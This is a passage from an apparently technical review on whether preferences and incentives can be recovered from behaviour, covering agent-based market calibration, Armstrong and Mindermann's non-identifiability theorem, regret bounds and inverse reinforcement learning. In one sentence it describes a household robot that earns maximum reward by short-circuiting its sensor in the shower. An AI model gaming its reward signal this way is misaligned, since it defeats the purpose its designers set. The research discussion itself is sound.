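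Stillman, Baggott and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Calibration of Market Simulations using Neural Density Estimators and Embedding Networks*, tried the method on two simulated markets. They ran 10,000 simulations and kept 1,000 for testing. In the simpler market, "zero-intelligence" traders place and cancel orders at random, and the network had to recover four parameters: the rates of limit orders, market orders and cancellations, and the typical distance of limit orders from the current price. The posterior for the market-order rate spread across the prior's whole range and in one version had two separate peaks. The network did better on the other three, though the posterior for the distance sometimes had a long tail.

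The second market was an extended Chiarella model. Its fundamental and momentum traders resemble the fundamentalists and chartists of the Jacob Leal model, and its noise traders act at random. Of the model's six parameters, the network recovered well the strength of the fundamental and noise traders and the overall size of momentum demand over short and longer horizons. The posteriors for the remaining momentum parameters spread across the prior.

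Stillman and colleagues describe the accuracy as high and report root-mean-square errors of 1.21 at best for the first model and 0.77 for the second. They do not state the scale, so these errors are hard to interpret. If it is the logarithmic scale of the priors, a modeller who ignored the data and always guessed the middle of each range would do better, with errors of about 0.46 and 0.54. The shapes of the posteriors are more informative than the overall errors and suggest partial success.

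The failure on the market-order rate probably has the same cause as in 2016. The network received either the price and volume of orders waiting at the best bid and ask, or a volume-weighted average of the best quotes. Neither input included a count of trades, which would have revealed the rate almost directly.

Brock and Hommes's 1998 model of asset prices allows a stricter test. Its traders choose between forecasting rules, each with a trend coefficient (how far the trader expects the current deviation from fundamental value to continue) and a bias. The model has no order book, and a formula gives the probability of each next price, so researchers can compute a nearly exact posterior and check the network against it. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, trained a second network to generate some of the training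 data. They needed 90% fewer simulations than the standard method, and their posteriors were on average closer to the reference. This matters for larger market models, where simulation time limits what a modeller can try.

Platt, too, later had better results with this model. In *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019), Bayesian estimates came close to the true parameter values, though they were more uncertain when more parameters were free.

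However, these tests mostly concern what traders believe. The model also contains an intensity of choice, which measures how strongly traders respond to differences in profit. *Deep Generative Quantile Bayes* (2024) and *Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models* (2023) both use the Brock–Hommes model as a benchmark and fix the intensity of choice at 120, so a method can pass such a test without recovering anything like an incentive.

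### When researchers observe every interaction

If missing data were the whole problem, a complete record of who did what should solve it. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* uses a nearly complete record, in a model of opinions rather than markets. Two agents meet at random, and if their opinions differ by less than a threshold, the confidence bound, each moves towards the other by a fixed fraction of the difference, the convergence rate. The researchers knew every starting opinion, every meeting and whether each meeting changed the agents' opinions.

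When they knew the convergence rate, they could recover the confidence bound almost perfectly, with an average error of around 0.001 even with ten agents. But when they knew the bound and estimated the rate by maximum likelihood (choosing the value that makes the observed record most probable), the estimates were on average about 10–15% too high, and longer records did not remove the bias. They suggest that the bias arises because only successful meetings carry information about the rate, and success is more likely when opinions have already converged, which happens sooner when the rate is high. When they estimated both parameters together, some true values produced several local optima connected by a flat valley.

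The study shows that a modeller cannot assume that detailed data and a standard estimator will give the right answer, even with only one unknown parameter. It is not strong evidence that the convergence rate cannot be identified from the data. An estimator can be biased even when different rates predict different data, and a researcher could measure the bias in simulations and correct for it. The experiments on the rate also used a true value of 0.5, the top of the range the model allows, so the bias may be different at lower values.

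### How strongly traders respond to profit

Traders in the Brock–Hommes model switch between forecasting rules according to a softmax function. The intensity of choice, β, multiplies U_h, the recent profit of rule h, and has the same role as 1/ζ in the Jacob Leal model. If β is zero, traders ignore profit.

Kukacka and Barunik (2017), in *Estimation of financial agent-based models with simulated maximum likelihood*, mainly aimed to estimate this parameter. For each day, their method simulates many possible next prices from the prices so far, smooths them into a probability curve, and uses the curve to estimate how probable the actual next price was. It then searches for the parameters that make the whole series most probable. They tested it on 1,000 simulated series of 5,000 observations each.

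The average estimates were almost exactly right, but random guesses would also have been right on average, because the search range was centred on the true β. It ran from −β to 3β, or from −0.5 to 0.5 when the true β was zero. The spread of the estimates is therefore a better test. The last column of the table gives the spread of random guesses from the same range, calculated from its width.

| True intensity of choice | Estimated alone | Estimated with the beliefs of trend followers | Estimated with the beliefs of contrarians | Random guesses |
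|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 11.5 |

*Standard deviations of the estimates. The tests in the second column used more trading strategies and different levels of noise from those in the next two.*

The method clearly recovers β, the strength of the traders' response to profit, when that response is strong. With a true β of 3 or 10, the estimates are far closer together than random guesses, even when the method also has to estimate the trend coefficient and bias of a second group of traders. With a true β of 0 or 0.5, this joint estimation does little better than guessing and sometimes does worse. Kukacka and Barunik found, as others had before them, that the likelihood is very flat in the direction of β, because changes in the other parameters can largely compensate for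 a change in β. The traders' beliefs were easy to recover in all these tests.

Weak responses matter most in practice. Kukacka and Barunik reviewed earlier work and found that most estimates of the intensity of choice were single digits, often close to zero and statistically insignificant. The number has no fixed unit, however, and is hard to compare between models. In their own estimates for six stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225, the belief parameters were clearly significant but the intensity of choice was also insignificant. This could mean that investors hardly respond to the relative profits of trading strategies, or that they do respond and the method cannot detect it.

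Estimation looks more promising in some other models. Kukacka and Sacht (2023), in *Estimation of Heuristic Switching in Behavioral Macroeconomic Models*, report that simulated maximum likelihood identifies behavioural effects that standard methods miss in a macroeconomic model.

There is also a structural limit in the formula for profit. Leaving out the time subscripts, it is

U_h = (excess return) × (expected excess return under rule h) / (aσ²),

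where a is the traders' aversion to risk and σ² is the variance they expect. Neither a nor σ² appears anywhere else in the equations for the price, so prices depend on β only through the ratio β/(aσ²). A market whose traders are twice as averse to risk and respond twice as sharply to profit would produce exactly the same prices. Kukacka and Barunik set 1/(aσ²) to 1, which is convenient for testing the estimator, but it means that even a perfect recovery gives only the ratio. Data on how much each trader holds could help, because the size of a position also depends on aσ². This supports the general point about collecting more than prices, though a modeller would still have to separate a from σ².

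### Calibrating the market and assuming the traders

Some modellers avoid the problem by not estimating incentives. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) model a market with learning traders and a market maker who sets the price. They calibrate eight parameters to eight statistics, including volatility and the effect of orders on the price. Seven of the parameters describe the market maker's pricing and the asset's fundamental value. The traders' risk aversion and learning rates come from existing literature and stay fixed during the calibration.

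The eighth parameter, κ, does belong to the traders' objective. Each trader chooses a position D to maximise

D·r − (γ/2)σ²D² − ((κ + λ)/2)(D − D₀)²,

where D₀ is the previous position, r the expected return, γ the aversion to risk, σ² the perceived variance, and λ the trader's own estimate of the cost of trading. So κ measures how much a trader dislikes changing position. Qiu and Han calibrate it mainly from the tendency of orders to follow earlier orders in the same direction.

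The result depends on the γ they assume. In the solution, the weight on the old position is (κ + λ)/(γσ² + κ + λ). If γ were twice as large, κ + λ would also have to be twice as large for positions to be equally persistent. Fixing γ is reasonable for their purpose of studying what happens when traders process information in similar ways, and they plan to vary it as a check. But a successful calibration would not be evidence that risk aversion can be inferred from market data, since the modellers assumed its value.

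### Recovery from a model's own simulations

Almost all the successful recoveries so far have used simulated data, for which the model is correct by construction. A researcher studying real traders also needs to know that the model describes them. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, which concerns laboratory tasks, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) use recovery simulations to validate the method and then evaluate the model separately against human data.

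An agent might pick A 88% of the time purely out of habit, and keep doing so whatever the reward for A. A researcher who fits the softmax rule will still get b·d = 2. With 10,000 choices the confidence interval will be narrow, and a recovery test on softmax agents will show that the estimator recovers b·d accurately. More data would make the estimate more precise, but b still wouldn't measure the agent's sensitivity to reward, because the agent has none.

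Kukacka and Barunik show that a much smaller error in the model can have a similar effect. They simulated markets in which traders ignored profit and each random shock carried over a tenth of the one before. Their estimator assumed independent shocks. Half or more of its estimates of the intensity of choice were 0.5, the highest value allowed. A researcher with only these prices would have concluded that traders were chasing profit. When the carry-over was negative, the estimates were too low instead.

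The same problem arises with real data, where the true parameters are unknown. Stillman and colleagues applied their trained networks to a day of trading in a futures contract in Hong Kong. For the extended Chiarella model, the posteriors for the fundamental and noise traders were again fairly narrow. Simulations with the fitted parameters reproduced several features of that day, including the frequency of extreme returns and the link between volume and volatility. But large losses outweighed large gains in the simulated returns, while gains slightly outweighed losses in the real ones. The simulated market also became more volatile when prices fell, but the real market did not that day.

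Stillman and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior is valid only if the model can describe the process that generated the data. A narrow posterior means that few parameter values are plausible within the model, even if none of them fits well. They also fitted the zero-intelligence model, whose traders have no aims, to the same day's data. It reproduced broadly the same features as the Chiarella model, whose traders act on value and trends.

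## The case that behaviour cannot separate preferences from rationality

The estimates of traders' incentives in the previous section all relied on a rule the researchers chose for how traders respond to profit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer from behaviour without knowing the rule. People forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. An observer who assumes that they choose well apart from random noise will mistake a repeated error for a preference. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer two unknowns, the planner and the reward function, from a single policy.

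Armstrong and Mindermann rule out any shortage of data by assuming that the observer knows the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and exactly how the environment responds to each action. Such an observer can already predict every choice, so anything still undetermined is structurally non-identifiable, meaning that further observation would not settle it.

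### The theorem and its proof

Write p(R) for the policy that a planner p produces from a reward function R. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The main part of Theorem 1 is:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Let p be the planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for any R, so the policy rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, only those that could not produce π from any reward function.

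In the two-option example, only the softmax rule limited the answers to the curve b·d = 2. Without it, d could have any value, including zero.

Probabilities don't get round the theorem by themselves. To judge how well a reward explains a policy, a Bayesian observer computes

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The observer needs P(p), a prior belief about how people turn wants into actions, before the behaviour can count for or against any reward.

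Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the order of preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees optimal behaviour in enough different environments. But more environments don't necessarily separate preferences from rationality, because a planner can be rational in some situations and act against its own preferences in others.

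### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose an assistant takes over a trader's account for 100 days and must either buy or sell each day. Either the trader gains 1 from every purchase and loses 1 from every sale, or it is the other way round. The assistant doesn't know which. Regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the chosen policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

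If the assistant always buys, its regret is 0 in one case and 200 in the other. If it tosses a coin each day, its expected regret is 100 in both cases. No strategy can guarantee an expected regret below 100, half of the largest possible regret.

The general bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that receives the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Applied to an assistant that doesn't know a person's reward function, their result is that for any policy π,

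max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · (the largest regret of any policy under any R).

The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, which is −R if rewards lie between −1 and 1. Some R has the largest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. If the assistant's policy earns V under this R, its regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. These add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so one of them must be at least half that.

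The person's behaviour enters this proof only through Theorem 1, which shows that the observer cannot use behaviour to exclude either R or −R. The bound is for the worst case, and an observer with good reason to think some rewards far more likely than others could expect to do much better. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising because they allowed the signal to be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that favouring simple explanations, the usual remedy for such results, fails.

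### Three explanations of a trader who always buys

Take a trader who buys in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's recipe gives three explanations of this policy, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for anything else | How the planner chooses | How to serve this trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep buying |
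| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop buying |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buys whatever the rewards are | Nothing matters |

All three predict the trader's behaviour perfectly, and so does the more ordinary explanation that the trader wants a comfortable retirement and is too optimistic about share prices. An assistant acting on that explanation might advise buying less. The first three can be constructed for any policy, however complicated. The greedy version assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person would do in each state and 0 to everything else.

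### Why simplicity does not exclude them

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. An observer who applies Occam's razor in this form gives more prior probability to explanations with shorter programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit of program length.

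Suppose the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with a person's policy takes a million bits to describe. A program can run that planner on that reward to obtain the policy, then convert the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. The greedy planner, for example, is just a loop that finds the largest number. If these instructions take 200 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and the extra 200 stay the same however complicated the person is. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest.

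Reversing a person's preferences lengthens the program even less, by only two minus signs. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do. Applied to −R, it flips the sign back and returns p(R), the same policy as before. The behaviour of a trader who wants to be rich and often gets it wrong therefore also fits a trader who wants to be poor and often gets it wrong.

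If an explanation's prior probability halves with each extra bit, even a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times more likely than another. But when the difference is that small, which explanation is shorter may depend on the programming language. If the language's built-in search command finds minima instead of maxima, the reversed trader may have the shorter program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward and runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair looks slower because it requires running the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketched a program that avoids this if the planner can read the reward function's code. Judging simplicity by the reward alone favours the indifferent explanation with a reward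 of zero, while judging it by the planner alone favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

### The part of the argument without a proof

The theorem, the regret bound and the low complexity of the degenerate pairs all have proofs, the last on the condition that the programming language can express the wrapping steps briefly. The proofs do not establish how complex the reasonable explanation is, meaning the one that matches human judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong. If it were the simplest explanation, Occam's razor would still favour it, though only by a small margin. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that its complexity is well above the minimum, and give three qualitative arguments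 for this.

First, human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to reproduce the size of every such bias in every situation. Second, judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people asked about a well-known puzzle in decision theory disagreed about the rational answer and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any explanation therefore involves many choices that the policy doesn't settle. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of reading preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

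These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy it explains, which the conjecture requires. A person's behaviour is also extremely complicated, and the shortest program for it might combine wants, beliefs and biases in roughly the way people suppose. The degenerate explanations would then contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not rule this out.

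The same reasoning also seems to undermine physics. Physicists explain events with initial conditions and laws, but one could instead propose empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This theory can be almost as short as the true one, because the list can be generated from the true one. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

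The comparison fails in one respect. If two physical theories predict the same observations, a physicist who only wants predictions can use either. An assistant that maximises a person's reward function has to choose between the table's first two explanations, because they call for opposite actions. Armstrong's later essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them. But physicists also need the right decomposition when they ask what would have happened under other conditions, because the theory with the all-inclusive law is useless for answering such questions.

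Armstrong restated his case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. A reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour can be used to compute both their policy and how far each action falls short of the best one. The degenerate explanations give the same shortfall at every step. If no short program can derive the real pattern of shortfalls from the policy, the reasonable explanation must be the longer one.

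The two sides disagree about whether the shortest program for the policy already contains the person's wants and biases. If it does, specifying the shortfalls takes almost no extra code. People have long failed to find such a program, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has a complete record of any person's policy and no general procedure can find shortest programs. The conjecture could be true, but the argument for it is much less secure than the theorem.

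### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which the program for the reasonable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the wrapping steps to be short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

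The most natural objection to their result is that people read each other's wishes every day and are often right. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong attributes this to a shared capacity for empathy. Evolution gave people similar mechanisms for interpreting behaviour, so two observers tend to agree with each other and with the person they observe. In effect, people share a language in which reasonable explanations are short. They did not get this language from watching behaviour alone, and Armstrong expects it to work less well for minds unlike their own.

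The result may also depend on this measure of simplicity. Rohin Shah republished Armstrong's earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, with a note that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. The proof does not clearly carry over to regularisation, the techniques machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models, though Shah considers it suggestive.

### Normative assumptions

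Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy, and gives as an example the assumption that people's statements of regret are accurate. Requiring b to be positive in the two-option example is another such assumption.

Armstrong's *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* shows how quickly the need for such assumptions arises. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. Before each sale the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 and describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The bids are:

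| | Sweet | Sour |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer mentions 60 | €50 | €40 |
| Auctioneer mentions 0 | €30 | €20 |

The person may value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, with the irrelevant number biasing the bid €10 up or down. Or the number may not be a bias, because the person gets €10 worth of pleasure from naming a price near one they have just heard. The person may also prefer dark chocolate, valuing it at €40 and milk at €30. The word "sweet" would then add €10 to the bid for milk, and "sour" would take €10 off the bid for dark, either as a bias or because the description changes how much the person enjoys the chocolate. Combining the two explanations of the number with the three of the chocolate gives six, so an observer needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6, more bits of information to choose among them.

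An obvious experiment is to let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching it should pick 0 and get the pleasure at a lower price, while someone who knows they are biased might pick their own valuation to cancel the effect. This would separate some of the six. But if the bidder picks their own valuation, the choice can still be explained as fully rational by adding a new pleasure, that of naming one's valuation when asked. Armstrong grants that this sounds contrived, but argues that it does because readers already assume a good deal about people, for instance that they want more money and know roughly how to get it. An AI that learns only from behaviour would have to be given those assumptions.

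It is disputed whether a few assumptions would be enough. In the discussion below Armstrong's earlier essay, one critic described using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm. This single observation, together with the assumption that people usually act in line with their wishes, excludes reversed preferences. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to exclude, but many wrong ones would remain, some of them simpler than the right one. Shah added that even plausible assumptions can mislead. If human actions make a dystopian future more likely than random actions would, an observer who assumes that people are good at getting what they want might conclude that people want the dystopia. The critic's approach probably removes the worst errors, but neither side listed a set of assumptions and showed that it leads to the right answer.

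*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether a system could learn the planner from data. In some cases, this led to better estimates of the reward than a wrong assumption about the planner. However, the learned planner had to be an approximation that a neural network could train, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than the flexibility improved it. The paper recommends combining learning with what is already known about human biases.

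*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the framework's assumption that people approximately maximise a reward function. If they don't, there is no true planner and reward for an observer to find. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) concludes on mathematical grounds that a given system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and that it may be impossible in principle to distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

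### Does the argument apply to every agent?

The proof of Theorem 1 uses no facts about people, so the theorem also applies to trading programs and thermostats. Armstrong illustrates this with a machine that presses one button until an observer presses an override, then presses a second button until the next override switches it back. The machine may want to press the first button and lose control of itself when overridden, it may have wanted to press the second all along and be freed by the override, or the override may change what it enjoys. All three interpretations fit the machine's algorithm, even though that algorithm is fully known.

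However, whether the conjecture about complexity holds depends on the agent. Suppose a program calculates exactly which orders will maximise its profit. Its policy might fill an enormous table, but it can be described briefly as a search routine with the goal of maximising profit. The intended explanation is likely to be the simplest, or close to it, so Occam's razor would work much better than it does for a person with hundreds of biases. It would still give almost no reason to prefer this explanation to one in which the program's goal is to lose money and it always chooses badly.

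The proof of Theorem 1 depends on choosing a planner to suit the policy, so it no longer applies if the planner is already known. Rawat and Rust point out, however, that different rewards can still lead to the same behaviour.

How much an observer then learns depends on the kind of planner. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* for agents that are still learning what they like. They first consider a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero over time. An observer can find the learner's best action by assuming that it is the latest one, but no method can reliably recover how much better that action is. If such a learner ends up always buying, the observer cannot reliably tell whether buying is worth slightly more than the alternative or far more.

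Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner that follows the softmax rule with a known sensitivity and gradually discovers the true rewards. It keeps making mistakes, but the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the learner makes it. An observer who also knows the sum of the rewards can estimate each reward from how often the learner takes each action.

An observer might also learn about the planner by looking inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win and have inferred from his confidence that he will. Both explanations fit her decision, but her reasoning would use the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second.

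Seeing the algorithm helps only if the observer can tell what its parts represent. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong imagines a complete diagram of an agent with the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" erased. Swapping the two labels may leave the diagram just as consistent. One way to restore them is to assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and so label the part that new observations alter least "preferences". Commenters suggested that no part may hold the preferences, because "preferences" may be a description that onlookers apply to the whole system.

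## The case that known structure makes preferences recoverable

Armstrong and Mindermann allowed the planner to be anything. Economists who estimate structural models, and most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, instead assume a particular planner. They can then work out exactly what they cannot infer about preferences from behaviour, and they have several ways to supply the missing information.

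In their August 2026 survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust explain why economists want the reward function and not just a good imitation of behaviour. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions. A model that only copied Danish drivers' current behaviour could not have predicted these effects.

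### Choices reveal differences in long-run value

The agents in these models look ahead. The long-run value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, β the discount factor, s′ the next state and V(s′) the value of being there. The agent chooses by the softmax rule, with long-run value in place of immediate reward:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)).

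The sensitivity b is fixed at 1 here, which sets the units of reward. Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

So an observer with unlimited data learns only how much Q differs between actions in the same state, because adding 100 to the value of every action in a state would leave the agent's choices unchanged. For the agent that picks A 88% of the time, the difference of about 2 in Q could come from the reward now or from what happens later.

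Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many more numbers are needed to recover a reward function from a policy. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers missing, one for each state.

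Economists usually explain the randomness in the agent's choices by supposing that the agent always takes the best action, but that each action's reward has a random part which only the agent sees. If these random parts are independent and have an extreme-value distribution, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule. Many machine-learning researchers instead suppose that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Rawat and Rust show that both accounts give the same choice probabilities. The accounts differ in what a rare choice means, which matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because the agent may have had a good reason for that choice that the observer couldn't see.

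Randomness also makes the observer's task easier. A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much, and it always fits a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then optimal. A softmax agent with zero reward would choose each action equally often, so an observer can easily rule out zero reward if the agent favours some actions.

### The rewards that fit a policy

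In the economists' version of the model, the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). The softmax rule then becomes log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and substituting the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β·E[V(s′)].

If the observer knows the policy, the discount factor and where each action leads, V is the only unknown on the right-hand side. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any function V, and that each choice yields exactly one reward function, which reproduces the policy perfectly.

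The simplest choice, V = 0, gives the log-probability reward mentioned earlier, log π(a|s). This reward always fits the observed policy because, if every state is worth zero, Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) and V(s) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which matches the assumption. An agent with this reward does not need to look ahead, because all states are equally good. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the agent is short-sighted in this way.

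Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by what Ng, Harada and Russell called potential shaping in 1999:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where h assigns an arbitrary number to each state. The agent receives a bonus of β·h(s′) for the state it is heading to and pays h(s) for the state it is leaving. On the next step it has to pay back h(s′), which discounting reduces to exactly the bonus it has just received. Over a whole lifetime everything cancels except the first payment, −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot avoid that payment, so it has no effect on what the agent does.

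### Two agents who behave alike until the world changes

Suppose an agent lives in one of two places, A or B, and can stay or move at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9. One such agent, the resident, likes living in B. Setting h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10 turns the resident's rewards into those of a second agent, the traveller, who loves the trip from A to B and hates the trip back.

| Action | Resident's reward | Traveller's reward | Long-run value for the resident | Long-run value for the traveller |
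|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | 16.2 | 6.2 |

For simplicity, the long-run values assume that the agent acts optimally after the first step. The resident can earn 2 a step in B forever, worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so moving from A is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying in A for one more step and then moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. The traveller earns 9 for the trip and then 1 a step, so moving is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 as well.

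Both agents value moving from A 0.8 more than staying there, and staying in B 3.8 more than moving. If they choose by softmax, both move from A 69% of the time and stay in B 98% of the time, so an observer can't tell them apart however long the observation lasts.

Suppose the road is rerouted so that moving from A leads back to A. The resident gains nothing from the trip, so he prefers to stay for a reward of 1. The traveller still gets 9 for setting off, so he prefers to move. An observer who had fitted the wrong reward would mispredict this behaviour, despite having predicted all the earlier behaviour perfectly.

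The example assumes that each reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let rewards depend on the next state. The traveller's 9 is then a bonus for arriving in B and no longer applies if the road stops going there, so potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment. But the observer can assign any reward to a trip from A that ends in A without affecting the fit, because nobody has ever seen one. Skalse and Abate conclude that an inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to work in new environments.

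### An action whose reward is known

Economists most often make preferences recoverable by assuming the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. This supplies the one missing number per state.

Suppose the observer assumes that moving has a reward of 0 in both places. Moving is the better action in A, so V(A) = 0.9·V(B). Staying in B is worth 3.8 more than moving, so V(B) = 0.9·V(A) + 3.8. These equations give V(A) = 18 and V(B) = 20. The reward for staying is therefore 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 in B and 17.2 − 0.9 × 18 = 1 in A, which are the resident's true rewards.

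But the traveller makes the same choices, so an observer who watched the traveller and made the same assumption would also arrive at 1 and 2. Those values would be wrong even though they fit the choices perfectly. The anchor picks out one reward from all those that fit, but the choices don't show whether it is the right one. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

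Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader who gives up gets nothing more from the story, so Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting, and all rewards after it, to zero. This let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current chapter from their anticipation of later ones and simulate other pricing schemes. The assumption would fail if readers hated quitting at a cliffhanger, and the model would then count their reluctance as enjoyment of the next chapter.

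Another way to supply the missing numbers is to restrict the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to represent a reward plus a shaping term, which was meant to absorb whatever depended on the environment. They proved that this recovers the reward up to a constant if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the reward depends only on the state. In a test with a simulated four-legged ant, they disabled two legs after training. An ant that had learned by imitation failed completely, but another ant trained on the recovered reward learned a new way to crawl.

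Unlike an anchor, this restriction can sometimes be tested. If the resident's reward depended only on the place, staying and moving would differ only in where they lead, so the preference for heading to B would be equally strong in A and in B. The observed preferences are 0.8 in A and 3.8 in B, so an observer can reject the restriction. Rawat and Rust note that the restriction rarely suits economic problems, where people usually care about what they do as well as where they end up.

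### Beliefs and the discount factor

The calculation above also assumes that the observer knows what the agent believes about the results of its actions. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they can estimate from the data. If this assumption is wrong, the estimated reward will be wrong too. For example, if a driver takes a slow road because she thinks it is fast, an observer who assumes she knows its true speed will conclude that she likes something else about it, such as the scenery.

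When the reward is known, behaviour can also be used to infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues, in a study that Rawat and Rust cite, inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. They could do this because the reward was known to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Auction rules can provide similar outside information about what a bidder gains.

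The discount factor, β, matters just as much. The table shows what an observer would infer from the resident's choices by correctly anchoring the reward for moving at 0 but assuming different values of β.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred reward for staying in A | Inferred reward for staying in B | Prediction when moving from A leads back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | 1 | 2 | Prefers to stay |
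| 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.53 | Prefers to stay |
| 0.2 | −0.17 | 3.17 | Prefers to move |

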